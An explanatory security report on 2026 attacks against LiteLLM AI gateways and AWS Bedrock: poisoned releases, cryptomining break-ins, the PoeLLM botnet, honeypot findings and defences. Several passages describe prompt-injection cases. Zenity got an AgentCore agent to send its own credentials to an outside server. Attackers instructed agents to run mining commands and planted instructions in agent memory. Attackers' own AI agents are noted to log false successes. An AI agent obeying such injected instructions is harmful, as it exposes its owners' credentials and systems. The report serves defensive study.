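The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security. The Docker images stayed up longer, from 11:46 to 14:20. One was labelled "latest", so a server set to fetch the newest image automatically could have installed the malware without anybody choosing version 1.107.0.

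Wiz put the number of PyPI downloads at about 49,000. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, though the news site The Record wrote that the attack was believed to have hit tens of thousands of users.

The malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, saved browser logins and the login files of AI coding agents. On a gateway with a database, it also tried to copy the stored provider keys. Jensen and Wang concluded that the attacker was after the keys for calling AI models, or "upstream inference API tokens" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*). About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was already testing stolen AWS credentials on Bedrock.

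Installing a clean version doesn't undo such a theft, so anyone who had installed 1.107.0 also had to replace every credential the malware could have reached. On 23 October, BerriAI changed the key it uses to sign Docker images. In November it switched to keyless signing, according to LiteLLM, so there is no longer a stored signing key to steal. This is sensible, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker didn't need to steal the signing key. Revoking the leaked master key in May would have stopped the attack, and a token with fewer rights might have.

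The March attack had a similar origin. SOCRadar traces it to a credential that somebody had replaced but not fully revoked.

### Could a LiteLLM flaw explain the June break-in?

CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to the KEV catalogue on 8 June, four days before the mining at Darktrace's customer. The flaw had been public since at least 8 May, the date of *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), its entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws.

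A break-in through LiteLLM is conceivable. Attackers were using the flaw by then, and many gateways were presumably still running old versions. The flaw lets an attacker run commands, which is enough to download and start a miner. In Microsoft's case, intruders who probably came in this way installed one.

But the date of the KEV listing is not evidence that attackers exploited the flaw in this case. A KEV entry means that somebody has exploited a flaw somewhere, and the attacks may have begun long before CISA listed it. Between March and October, hardly a month passed without a poisoned LiteLLM release, a new advisory or a KEV entry, so a break-in on almost any date in that period would have seemed connected to one of them.

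The customer's server may also not have met the requirements for exploiting the flaw. It had to be running a LiteLLM version older than 1.83.7, which had been available since the spring. The attacker had to be able to reach the gateway's own port, and needed either a valid key or a deployment that met the three conditions for the bypass. Darktrace reports only that the SSH port was open. It doesn't give the LiteLLM version or say whether outsiders could connect to the gateway.

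If the server was running version 1.84.0 or later, the intruder couldn't have got in through any of the four flaws in the table. If it was running an older version, the intruder might have used one of them, but the version number alone wouldn't prove it.

The March attack could in theory explain how somebody got the long-term AWS key used on 13 June. The malicious versions stole credentials, and a thief can keep a stolen key for months before using it. But nobody has reported that Darktrace's customer installed either version.

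## Was this an isolated case, and is it a new kind of attack?

Attackers hijacked many other AI servers, including gateways, in 2026 and often installed miners on them. Nobody has linked any of these attacks to the June case. The break-in at Darktrace's customer looks like ordinary cloud cryptojacking that happened to hit a gateway, whereas some other attackers targeted gateways for the keys stored in them.

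Most of the evidence comes from four companies. The network operator Lumen counted infected servers, Microsoft examined three break-ins, and Wiz and Amazon recorded what attackers sent to decoys. Their findings can't be combined into a total number of hijacked gateways.

### PoeLLM and its 3,400 servers

Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, published the largest count in October. It found that malware called PoeLLM had infected more than 3,400 servers since April, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, according to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM or Ollama.

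The team discovered PoeLLM in early June while investigating a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a corporate gateway appliance unrelated to AI. A hijacked Sentry device contacted the attacker's server, then began scanning for other vulnerable machines. Contact with a Russian mining service was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*.

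The attacker seems to have tested the malware in April and started scanning widely in May. The scans mostly checked port 3000, the default for a PDF converter called Gotenberg, and port 4000, the default for LiteLLM. When a scan found a vulnerable server, another machine sent that server a request that made it download PoeLLM. On LiteLLM servers, this request probably exploited CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in the function for testing tools. Ankura (2026) reports that the attacker combined this flaw with the login bypass, so they didn't need a key.

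An infected server mines cryptocurrency with XMRig and a second program called Iron. It also gives the attacker remote access and helps find and infect more servers, so the botnet (a group of hijacked machines under common control) can grow with little work from its operator.

PoeLLM gets the address of its control server from a poem on GitHub. The malware takes the words at four fixed places in the poem and looks up a number for each in a built-in dictionary. Together, the four numbers form the server's IP address. The attacker can move the whole botnet to a new control server by changing just those four words, and did so 11 times after posting the poem on 13 April. Three of the 12 control servers were still active when Lumen published its findings.

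The poem hides an address and has no effect on any AI model. TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'* says that Black Lotus Labs calls it "adversarial poetry", a term also used for verses written to make a model break its rules. Tom's Hardware points out that the two are unrelated.

According to Ankura, at most about 800 of the 3,400 infected servers were active in a single day. If each mined as slowly as the small server in the earlier example, together they would have earned about $19 a day at the late-November price, though the real machines may well have been faster.

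We also can't tell from the total how many gateways PoeLLM infected. Hundreds of the victims ran Gotenberg or Gitea, a program for hosting source code, and the published accounts don't break down the rest into LiteLLM and Ollama. Wiz's scan of the public internet, published in September, covered roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways. If most of PoeLLM's victims had been gateways, the botnet would have infected more than half as many gateways as Wiz scanned. That seems high, even though the botnet's total covers several months and Wiz may have missed some gateways. Many of the victims probably ran Ollama.

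Still, this is the best evidence that mining on AI servers is common, because Lumen counted machines that attackers had actually infected. The count includes only one operator's victims.

### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

In August, Microsoft described break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway and at two other kinds of AI server. Unlike Darktrace in June, Microsoft had records of the programs that ran on the machines, so it could follow the intruders' actions step by step.

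LiteLLM launched the intruders' first commands on the gateway, which is strong evidence that they got in through LiteLLM. They searched the running gateway's settings for anything that looked like a secret, including provider keys, the master key and the database connection string. They sent what they found to their own server and had two backup methods for sending it.

The intruders then downloaded more programs, one of which they disguised as Python. They looked for other people's miners on the machine and deleted the scheduled tasks that would have restarted them. A rival miner would have competed for the same processor and reduced the intruders' income. They also unlocked low-level processor settings that XMRig can adjust to compute RandomX faster.

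They used the stolen connection string to log in to the gateway's database and copy the tables of model configurations and virtual keys. They also added their own SSH key to an account on the server, so they could have logged in again even after the owner fixed LiteLLM.

Microsoft found mining software on the gateway but reports a connection to a mining pool in only one of the other cases. The evidence that these intruders stole secrets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they earned any coins. In June, by contrast, Darktrace saw connections to a pool but no theft of keys.

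The second server ran RAGFlow, which lets AI models search an organisation's documents. An intruder appears to have first tested whether they could make the server contact an outside address, and several days later they ran code on it. They altered RAGFlow to send them a copy of any provider key that a user entered or changed. The altered code loaded each time RAGFlow started, so a restart would not have removed it. Microsoft is confident that the intruder got in through RAGFlow, but is not confident about which flaw they used.

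The third server ran Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. The intruder probably used a flaw that let them skip the login, then created a task that ran commands. They searched the settings of other programs on the machine for passwords and keys, and started XMRig, which connected to a Monero pool.

Microsoft writes that the attackers in all three cases wanted credentials, lasting access and money from the victims' computing power. But it saw no miner on the RAGFlow server, where the intruder seems to have wanted only the keys.

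The three cases show what attackers did with AI servers, but not how often such attacks happen. Microsoft doesn't say how many investigations it chose them from, and a company that sells security software has little reason to publish uneventful ones. Microsoft does list one internet address that scanned several kinds of AI server, so at least one attacker was probably looking for AI software in general, although Microsoft doesn't attribute the three break-ins to the same group.

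### Attacks on decoys

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, also from August, describes attacks on honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and other AI programs. Some attackers only wanted to mine cryptocurrency. One gave LiteLLM a fake tool to test, which downloaded a miner, started it, and then replied as a real tool would, so the test appeared to have succeeded. The fake tool also deleted the miner's files, which doesn't stop a program already running on Linux but leaves little for an investigator to find on the disk.

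Other attackers were familiar with LiteLLM. They looked up the master key at the exact place in memory where the running gateway keeps it, and checked the folders where LiteLLM's settings are usually stored. On decoys that accepted the well-known default master key, they asked the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, run models at the owner's expense, or move on.

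Attackers also tried to mine through AI agents by sending them instructions to run a command. The command made the agent's machine contact an address that the attacker was watching, so the attacker could tell that it had run without seeing the agent's answer. Successful attempts installed the mining program XMRig on the decoy. Wiz did not capture the instructions and reconstructed them from the commands that followed, so their exact wording is a guess.

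An attacker put a miner on a decoy of Langflow, a program for building AI agents, in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder. An administrator who found such a folder on an AI server might well have left it alone.

Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes another miner made for AI servers. The attacker used Ollama's model-creation function to make a decoy server download and run the miner. The miner limited XMRig to half of the processor, which made the mining harder to notice, and sent its traffic through a network of other machines so that blocking known mining pools would not stop it. A scheduled task restarted the miner if someone shut it down.

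Wiz calls the attacks on its decoys "sustained" but doesn't say how many there were or how many people were behind them. Zenity Labs' decoys received hundreds of attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw on the day the flaw was fixed, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026). But one person with a script can make hundreds of attempts in a few minutes, so the number of attempts is weak evidence of the number of attackers.

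A honeypot also can't show how many real gateways attackers have entered. Its owner puts it where attackers will find it and often leaves it badly protected, whereas many real gateways are on private networks or require a strong key. But Wiz's honeypots do show that an exposed LiteLLM server is likely to attract people who know how LiteLLM works.

Placing decoys in different locations can help distinguish broad scans from targeted attacks. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes decoys spread across several cloud providers and regions. If the same request reaches all of them, somebody is probably scanning the whole internet. A request that reaches only one could be a targeted attack or a small scan.

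### AI agents that stole keys to keep running

Amazon's evidence comes from the working memory of attackers' AI agents. The agents included it in requests they sent to Amazon's decoys from 3 October to 5 November, Amazon's CJ Moses writes on the AWS security blog. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. One Artex agent divides a job into smaller tasks, and other agents carry them out.

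The agents relied on an AI model and sent some of their requests to Amazon's decoys, which imitated services that give access to models. Amazon could therefore read the operators' instructions and the agents' own accounts of what they had achieved.

The operators of the largest campaign paid for its searches with keys stolen from exposed AI applications. Their agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool. Cybernews reports that the operators had the agents work through countries in a fixed order and prioritize companies' live websites over personal projects. The agents also graded each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

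The attackers prioritized AI gateways that could hold keys for several model companies, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. One such gateway could supply the pool with several keys at once. The agents tried to get in through default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed settings files and known software flaws. They also searched GitHub and published software packages for keys that developers had left there by mistake.

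This is good evidence of what the operators wanted, since they never meant Amazon to see their instructions, but it is weaker evidence of what they achieved. The records name hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them. Amazon could not verify every result, and an AI agent can record a success that never happened. Amazon also saw only the campaigns whose agents happened to use its decoys, so there may have been others.

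Amazon has moderate confidence that several groups linked to China were responsible. The operators wrote in simplified Chinese, set their machines to Chinese time and told the agents to avoid targets in mainland China.

Artex is popular. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft of AWS* reports that the security company Censys found 1,465 machines with an Artex control page open to the internet. About 10% of them also ran another tool common in cyberattacks. The count doesn't measure attacks on gateways, because people can also use Artex for legitimate tests and to attack other kinds of systems.

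### Could one of these campaigns explain the June case?

Of the four, PoeLLM most closely matches the June case. By 12 June its operator had been scanning for LiteLLM's default port for weeks, and infected servers mined cryptocurrency with XMRig, the program Darktrace suspects was used in that case.

Other details fit less well. PoeLLM makes its victims scan for new ones, but Darktrace, which had records of the server's connections, did not report such scanning. Darktrace did see many connections to the SSH port. Groups of PoeLLM machines have started to target SSH ports too, but Black Lotus Labs describes this as recent and apparently still experimental.

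The June incident also resembles one of the attacks on Wiz's decoys. The miner in that attack arrived in a ZIP archive over unencrypted HTTP, as the suspected miner did in June. Software is so often delivered this way that the similarity is worth mentioning only because one server was a LiteLLM gateway and the other imitated one. A shared download server or mining account would be much stronger evidence of a connection, but nobody has reported one.

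The methods of the intruders Microsoft described differed from anything Darktrace recorded, but Darktrace had no server logs and could have missed a search for keys. The Artex campaigns can't explain the June case, because TechRadar dates the tool's release to late July.

### An old pattern on a new kind of server

Sean Malone of BeyondTrust sees little new in the June case. He told SiliconANGLE that without the AI branding it is "a cloud intrusion pattern we’ve been watching since at least 2018". The pattern is an SSH port open to the internet, attempts to guess a login, the usual XMRig miner and repeated connections to a mining pool.

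A well-known case from 2018 supports Malone's date. That February, the cloud security company RedLock reported that intruders had mined cryptocurrency in Tesla's cloud systems. They got in through a control page that had no password and belonged to Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. The page also exposed credentials for Tesla's AWS account, which gave access to stored vehicle data. The intruders hid their mining server behind an internet service company and kept the load on the processors low.

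Tesla's intruders did not come in through SSH, so the case only partly matches Malone's description. But it shares what made the June case interesting to others. The intruders had reached a system with access to much more than its own processor, and they are known only to have mined cryptocurrency with it.

Jason Soroko of Sectigo, which manages digital certificates, considers the server more important than the miner. Soroko told SiliconANGLE that a gateway connected to Bedrock "turned a routine cloud compromise into a warning about AI infrastructure". Soroko thinks that once such a gateway is exposed over SSH or has broad AWS permissions, it is a control point for an organisation's use of AI rather than an ordinary rented server.

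Darktrace takes a similar view. KBI.Media introduced its report by saying that the mining was "not abnormal" and that the gateway was the interesting part. It added that a more sophisticated attacker could "easily" have reached far more sensitive information and other connected systems. "Easily" is too strong, since the extent of the gateway's access is unknown.

The two sides agree more than their quotations suggest. Soroko calls the break-in routine, and Malone accepts that a gateway gives an intruder more to take. Darktrace argues that companies should protect AI servers as part of their cloud systems because both fail in the same ways, which is close to Malone's point. Security Buzz also describes the case as a familiar cloud risk that has spread to AI.

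They disagree about whether the value of the server makes the attack different. It does for the owner, because the possible damage is greater. But if an attack is new only when attackers have changed what they do, the server's value isn't enough to make this one new. It also matters whether the attackers chose the server because it was a gateway, used tools written for gateways, and wanted something that only a gateway would have.

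### Did the attackers want a gateway?

There is no sign of any of this in the June case. Bots try to log in to open SSH ports everywhere, and XMRig runs on almost any server. If the person behind the miner also made the failed Bedrock calls the next day, they may have been interested in AI models, but as far as anyone knows, they did not use the gateway's own access.

It is harder to tell whether PoeLLM's operator chose AI gateways deliberately. The simplest explanation is that the operator wanted any server with a known flaw, and that LiteLLM was popular and often out of date. The operator searched for LiteLLM's default port and exploited a LiteLLM flaw, but did the same with Gotenberg, a PDF converter that has no keys to AI models. Black Lotus Labs told The Register, as quoted by TechRadar, that the attacker might have run out of victims if they had relied on only one or two flaws.

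Lumen suggests that AI servers attract attackers because they may have valuable data and graphics processors, and Tom's Hardware repeats both reasons. Neither explains much about PoeLLM's use of gateways, because a gateway seldom needs a graphics processor and the published accounts describe mining, scanning and remote access rather than data theft. The remote access would have let the operator take keys later, so the botnet could become more dangerous than it has been.

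In Microsoft's gateway case, the intruders had code that looked for LiteLLM's tables by name, and they took keys as well as processor time. Some of the attackers on Wiz's decoys were equally prepared. Such preparation shows interest in gateways but doesn't require great skill, because LiteLLM's source code is public and anyone can look up where it stores secrets. Microsoft also noticed that several of the programs it found were unusually well organised, as AI-written code often is, but it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote them.

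The Artex campaign is the clearest case of attackers specifically seeking gateways. Their tool was general-purpose, but they aimed it at AI applications and prioritized gateways with keys for several companies. They needed working keys rather than faster processors, because the agents could not run without a model.

| Case | Chosen because it was a gateway? | Tools written for gateways? | Wanted what a gateway holds? |
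|---|---|---|---|
| June case | No sign of it | No sign of it | Only mining recorded |
| PoeLLM | Doubtful, since it also infected PDF converters | Only to get in | No sign of it |
| Microsoft's gateway case | Probably | Yes | Yes, but also installed a miner |
| Attacks on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys | Probably, in some cases | Yes | Some looked for keys, others mined |
| Main Artex campaign | Yes, along with other AI applications | A general tool with orders to find AI keys | Yes |

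Malone's description therefore fits the June case better than Soroko's. Soroko and Darktrace are right about what an intruder might do with a gateway, but the evidence comes from other attacks.

Attackers with tools for LiteLLM were probably already active in June, because Wiz published its findings in August and they covered 90 days. One of these attackers could have found the customer's server before somebody with an ordinary miner did. The table therefore doesn't show that attackers began with mining and discovered the keys only in autumn.

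In Microsoft's case, the attacker hunted for keys and mined cryptocurrency on the same gateway. Doing both makes sense for an attacker, since copying a key takes seconds and leaves the processor free for mining. An owner who finds a miner on a gateway therefore can't assume that the intruder did nothing else.

Even in the Artex campaign, Amazon considered the weaknesses largely familiar, according to Columbus Post, and saw the main difference in how quickly and persistently the agents tried them. The use of the stolen keys was less familiar. Mining on a victim's server earns a few cents a day, but attackers can use a stolen AI key directly to search for another key.

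## What would have revealed or prevented the break-in?

Darktrace's customer, rather than AWS, controlled the settings that could have kept the miner off the server. AWS divides security work with its customers under its shared responsibility model. AWS protects the data centres, the physical machines and the software that keeps customers' virtual servers separate. For Bedrock, it also looks after the machines that run the models. The customer decides who may use these services and protects whatever it installs on them.

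An EC2 instance is little more than a rented computer, so the customer chooses which ports are open, updates the operating system and LiteLLM, and assigns the server's role. With Bedrock, the customer manages permissions and keys and chooses what to log. An open SSH port, an outdated LiteLLM version and a leaked access key are all the customer's responsibility.

AWS made the same distinction between its services and the customer's settings after the intrusion that Sysdig investigated, in which somebody used a key from a public storage folder to become an administrator in eight minutes. AWS told The Register that its services had "operated as designed throughout the incident", according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. It blamed the customer's storage settings and advised customers to keep permissions narrow, manage credentials securely and turn on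 monitoring. The blame is fair for the folder, because AWS storage is private unless the customer opens it. But a product that works as designed can still make mistakes likely, and AWS has argued with researchers about this over another Bedrock product.

### The dispute over AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running AI agents. Nobody has connected it to the June case, but it shows what can go wrong on AWS's side. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine and gets temporary credentials from a metadata service much like the one on an EC2 instance.

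Zenity Labs built a test agent that could make web requests, then asked it in a chat to fetch its own credentials and send them to Zenity's server. The agent did so (Cornelißen, *AgentCorruption*, 2026). The credentials also worked outside AgentCore.

The theft would have mattered much less if the agent's role had covered only that agent. AWS's default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, which let the researchers download other agents' source code, read private conversations and fetch stored API keys. They could also plant instructions in another agent's long-term memory that would remain after the stolen credentials expired.

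Zenity reported the credential theft on 25 December 2025 and the role's broad permissions on 12 January 2026. On 14 February, AWS moved AgentCore to IMDSv2, a stricter version of the metadata service. Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September, so that fix came at least five months after Zenity reported the problem.

AWS says the research describes "expected and documented behavior", while SC Media calls that behavior a vulnerability. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, had found similar account-wide permissions in roles that an AgentCore setup tool creates. AWS replied that customers should not use those roles in production, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

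AWS chose the default role and was responsible for it, whether or not one calls it a vulnerability. Customers could have written a narrower role, but many keep defaults, especially when trying out a new product. Only AWS could make the default safer for all of them, and it eventually did.

The division was clearer with two other AgentCore flaws. One was in a service that AWS runs, so AWS fixed it without customers having to do anything (AWS, 2026). The other was in a Python library that customers install, so AWS had to ask them to upgrade to version 1.6.1 (AWS, 2026). The security company BeyondTrust then found a way around that fix, and customers had to upgrade again, to 1.18.1, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports.

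### Which records would have answered the open questions

Network records show which machines exchanged data, server records show who logged in and which programs ran, and control-plane records show requests to AWS. Darktrace had network and control-plane records but none from the server.

| Record | What it could show about the June case | On without setup? |
|---|---|---|
| Login log on the server | Whether an SSH login succeeded, for which account and from which address | Usually |
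| Log of programs on the server | Which program and account started the miner | Usually not |
| AWS flow logs | Which addresses exchanged data with the server, and how much | No |
| CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services | What somebody did with the gateway's role, including model calls | Yes, for 90 days |
| Bedrock's model invocation logging | The prompts and answers | No |
| LiteLLM's spending log | Which virtual key each request used | Only with a database |

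The login log would be the first place to look. If it showed an accepted login from an unfamiliar address shortly before the download, SSH would be by far the most likely entry point. If it showed only failed logins, LiteLLM or another program that accepts outside connections would be more likely. But the log is normally stored on the server, where an intruder with administrator rights can edit it.

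The log may also have disappeared when somebody shut the server down. Terminating an EC2 instance normally deletes its main disk, while stopping it normally keeps the disk, and Darktrace doesn't say which happened. Either would have cleared the server's memory, which can be the only place to find a miner that has deleted its own files.

A log of which programs started which others would help even if the login log was gone. Microsoft found this information the most useful early sign in its LiteLLM case. A gateway passes requests along, so it should rarely need to open a command shell or start a download tool. Operators usually have to install security software or configure Linux's audit system to record program starts.

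Microsoft also recommends alerts for changes to SSH keys and scheduled tasks, and for programs that run from temporary folders. One of its search queries detects a processor setting that miners change to compute RandomX faster. Few ordinary servers need that setting, so an alert for it should cause few false alarms.

CloudTrail records would show whether anybody had misused the gateway's role. By default, AWS keeps 90 days of these records for each region in Event history. Each record includes the time and type of the request and the caller's identity and IP address. Records of model calls also include the model's name but not the prompt.

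Investigators can easily miss the relevant entries. CloudTrail classes model calls as read-only because they change nothing in the account, so a filter that shows only changes hides them. The customer would also have to check every region in which the role could call models. CloudTrail keeps entries for 90 days by default, so those from 12 June expired around 10 September. The customer has lost them unless it exported them or had set up a trail, which keeps records longer.

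In its report, which KBI.Media reproduces, Darktrace argues that investigators need records from both the server and the control plane. Darktrace sells products that collect such records, but the gaps in the June evidence support its argument.

### Why a stolen model call looks normal

If the intruder had called Bedrock from the server instead of mining cryptocurrency, Darktrace's mining alert would not have gone off. The traffic would have gone to an AWS address that the gateway presumably contacted all day.

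One such call would not have stood out in CloudTrail either. The gateway's role is supposed to call models, the signature would be valid, and the request would come from the usual server. BeyondTrust makes the same point about AgentCore, where an attacker's activity can look like a legitimate application's. A call made from another computer with copied credentials is easier to spot, because the log records the server's role being used from an unfamiliar address.

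An unusual pattern of calls can reveal a break-in, such as a sharp rise in traffic at night, or the role suddenly calling a model or using a region that nobody in the company uses. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, looks for this kind of behaviour, and AWS has added detection of AI model abuse. The customer has to turn GuardDuty on and pay according to the volume of records it analyses. It will work less well on a gateway that serves a whole company, because a new project can also bring a new model and a jump in traffic.

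AWS suggests that customers can set up notifications for particular requests. An alarm for every model call would be useless on a busy gateway, but it could work well in an account or region that should have no AI traffic. Alarms are more useful for rare requests, such as those to create a user or raise a Bedrock quota. A gateway doesn't ordinarily need to make either request, and CloudTrail records both.

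The customer could also compare CloudTrail with LiteLLM's spending log. An intruder who calls Bedrock directly with the role's credentials leaves an entry in CloudTrail but none in LiteLLM. The totals won't match exactly, because LiteLLM retries failed requests, but thousands of extra calls in CloudTrail would be hard to explain. This comparison fails if the intruder sends requests through the gateway with somebody's virtual key, because the calls then appear in both logs under the name of a real user or team.

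A bill is the slowest warning. Cost alerts can arrive hours after the calls, when the victim may already owe a large sum.

### What it costs to keep the prompts

Bedrock's model invocation logging would show the customer what an intruder had asked the models, but only for calls made after the customer turned it on. Neither CloudTrail nor GuardDuty would show those prompts. AWS notes that intruders who start using Bedrock in an account that had no AI applications seldom turn on invocation logging.

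Logging costs little compared with using the models. In the earlier example of one request per second, each with 2,500 tokens of input and output, a day's text comes to roughly 0.86 GB at about four characters per token. At an assumed logging price of $0.50 per gigabyte, the customer would pay 43 cents a day to log requests that cost $1,944. Storing the logs adds to this cost over time, and images and other large inputs also increase it.

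Privacy is a better reason to hesitate about logging prompts and answers. The company in the first section that summarises customers' emails would have a second copy of every email in its logs, readable by anyone with access to them. AWS treated this kind of logging as a security flaw when the customer hadn't chosen it. AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) describes an AgentCore library that wrote complete, unmasked prompts and answers to the customer's logs on every call.

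Customers can reduce the privacy risk of logging by masking personal data in LiteLLM before the request reaches Bedrock, so that Bedrock's log contains only the masked version. They can also let only investigators read the log and delete entries after a month or two. With access and retention limited this way, a log seems worth having on a gateway with broad access. It may also deter thieves who avoid accounts with logging turned on.

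### Closing the way in

If the intruder got in by guessing an SSH login, closing port 22 to the public would have stopped the break-in. The customer could have allowed connections only from its own office or private network. It could also have closed the port completely and used AWS's Session Manager, which lets administrators reach a server through AWS. Session Manager would still leave some risk, because somebody who steals an AWS identity with the right permission can log in.

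Accepting only cryptographic keys would have defeated the guessing even with the port open. Neither measure helps if the intruder came in through LiteLLM.

Prompt patching covers that possibility, but it does not protect against a guessed password or a flaw without a fix. A first fix can also be incomplete, as happened with the AgentCore library. The poisoned LiteLLM releases are a reason to install a specific, checked version instead of whatever is newest.

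### Stopping the miner from reaching its pool

Outbound filtering would probably have stopped the mining no matter how the intruder got in. The operator lists the destinations the server needs, such as Bedrock and a few model providers, and a firewall blocks the rest. XMRig can't collect work or submit results if it can't reach a mining pool.

The suspected miner came from a bare IP address over port 80, while the mining pool had a domain name and used port 443. A rule allowing only outbound port 443 would have blocked that download but still let the server connect to the pool. Microsoft recommends blocking all outbound traffic by default, refusing connections to bare IP addresses, and filtering the rest by domain name. AWS's basic firewall rules for servers filter by address and port, so filtering by name requires an additional firewall or proxy. That firewall or proxy should run outside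 the server, because an intruder with administrator rights can change the server's own rules.

A list of allowed destinations also has to include some that an intruder can use. In Microsoft's Kestra case, the miner came from a public site for software releases, which an operator might well have allowed for updates. Filtering would still have blocked the connection to the mining pool, but it would not prevent an intruder from running up an AI bill, because the gateway must be able to reach Bedrock.

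Data can also leave through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into internet addresses. A program on the server can put a piece of stolen data into the name it looks up, and whoever controls that domain receives it. BeyondTrust used this method to exchange commands and data with an AgentCore sandbox that was supposed to have no network access, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). AWS considered the lookups intended behaviour, and advised customers to use a more isolated mode and a DNS firewall. An ordinary mining program would not be able to communicate this way without a special relay, but a provider key is short enough to send out in a few lookups.

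Filtering outbound traffic takes more work on a gateway than on most servers, because every new model provider or external tool needs an entry on the allowlist. A missing entry looks like an outage to users. The list can be very short for a gateway that calls only Bedrock, so there is little excuse for not having one.

### A narrow role and a broad one

The gateway's role had no effect on the mining, since a miner needs no AWS permissions. It determined what else the intruder could have done. This policy would let a gateway call one model in one region:

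```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID"
  }]
}
```

The two actions cover ordinary and streamed responses. The last line names the region and the model, with MODEL-ID as a placeholder. IAM denies anything that no policy allows, so the role can't list the other models, create users or read stored files. Some models need extra entries because AWS spreads their traffic over several regions.

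A broad policy is shorter, with "bedrock:\*" as the action and "\*" as the resource, and it allows every Bedrock action on every Bedrock resource in the account. An intruder could then try expensive models the customer never uses, and could turn off the logging of model calls first.

AWS's own sample policy instead denies the use of a named model. This is useful for blocking one expensive model, but the role keeps any other access that its policies allow. A list of permitted models is safer because it excludes models that AWS adds later.

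A company with many AWS accounts can also use service control policies to set limits on all of them, such as blocking Bedrock in regions it doesn't use. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer helps find roles with more permissions than they need.

A narrow role does not limit spending on the permitted model, so the customer should also keep its quota close to its actual usage.

Roles that look harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports that the security company Skyhawk took over a customer's whole AWS organisation from a low-privilege role, using only permissions that the customer had granted on purpose. Skyhawk sells the tool that did this and has not named the customer, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles the Sysdig case, where permission to change one small program led to an administrator's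 role. An intruder could not combine the two actions in the policy above to gain more access.

### Temporary credentials, IMDSv2 and spending limits

Replacing the IAM user's long-term access key with temporary credentials might have prevented the events of 13 June. A program that runs on AWS can usually use a role instead of a long-term key.

If the customer needed the key, it could have restricted the addresses from which AWS would accept it. The user's earlier requests had mostly come from Amazon addresses, and a rule allowing only the customer's own servers would have refused the requests from Vietnam. Allowing all Amazon addresses would be much weaker, because anyone can rent a server from Amazon. Columbus Post describes an intrusion investigated by the internet company Cloudflare in which a stolen token had neither address restrictions nor rate limits, and the attackers made about 400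 requests for database copies within an hour.

The older metadata service, IMDSv1, returns an instance's temporary credentials in response to a simple web request. An outsider who can make a program on the server fetch an address of their choice may therefore be able to get the credentials without logging in. IMDSv2 protects against this method by requiring the program to get a session token with a different type of request, then include the token when requesting the credentials. A program that only fetches addresses usually can't do both.

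This is a real danger for gateways, since the Artex agents that Amazon observed tried to reach metadata services in this way. But IMDSv2 would hardly have hindered the June intruder, who could start a miner on the server and so could also send the two requests that IMDSv2 requires. To keep the intruder from the credentials, the operator would have had to let only the gateway's own account contact the metadata service and prevent the intruder from acting as that account.

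Virtual keys with spending limits help contain the damage if somebody steals one team's key, because LiteLLM stops accepting the key when its budget runs out. Microsoft recommends issuing such keys to each team instead of sharing the master key. The limits would not have affected the miner or anyone calling Bedrock directly with the role's credentials.

For the customer in June, closing SSH and filtering outbound traffic would have been the most effective ways to prevent the mining. The narrow role would have been the most effective way to limit the damage if the intruder had a goal other than mining.

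### What to do after a break-in

The customer should first isolate the server by cutting its connections to everything except the investigators' machines, but leave it running. This stops the mining as effectively as a shutdown would and preserves the contents of memory. Changing AWS's basic firewall rules may not end connections that are already open, so the customer should check that the traffic has stopped. The customer should also detach the instance profile.

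Next, investigators copy the server's memory and take a snapshot of its disk, because anything they do on the server beforehand can overwrite traces of the intruder. They then export the CloudTrail entries and LiteLLM's logs before these expire or somebody deletes them.

Then the customer revokes and replaces every credential that the server could read. On a gateway, these may include provider keys, the master key, virtual keys, the database password and any AWS access keys in the settings. Issuing a new key is not enough if the old one still works, as BerriAI found in October. Temporary credentials that the intruder has copied remain valid until they expire, even after the customer detaches the instance profile, so an administrator has to block the role's existing sessions in IAM.

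Revoking the keys can't always wait until somebody has copied the disk. The thief who supplied Jet Night cost one victim about $2,000 a minute. The customer can revoke most keys from another computer while somebody else does the copying. Amazon advises organisations to assume that attackers will find exposed secrets quickly, according to Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale*, so it makes sense to replace the keys without waiting for proof that somebody took them.

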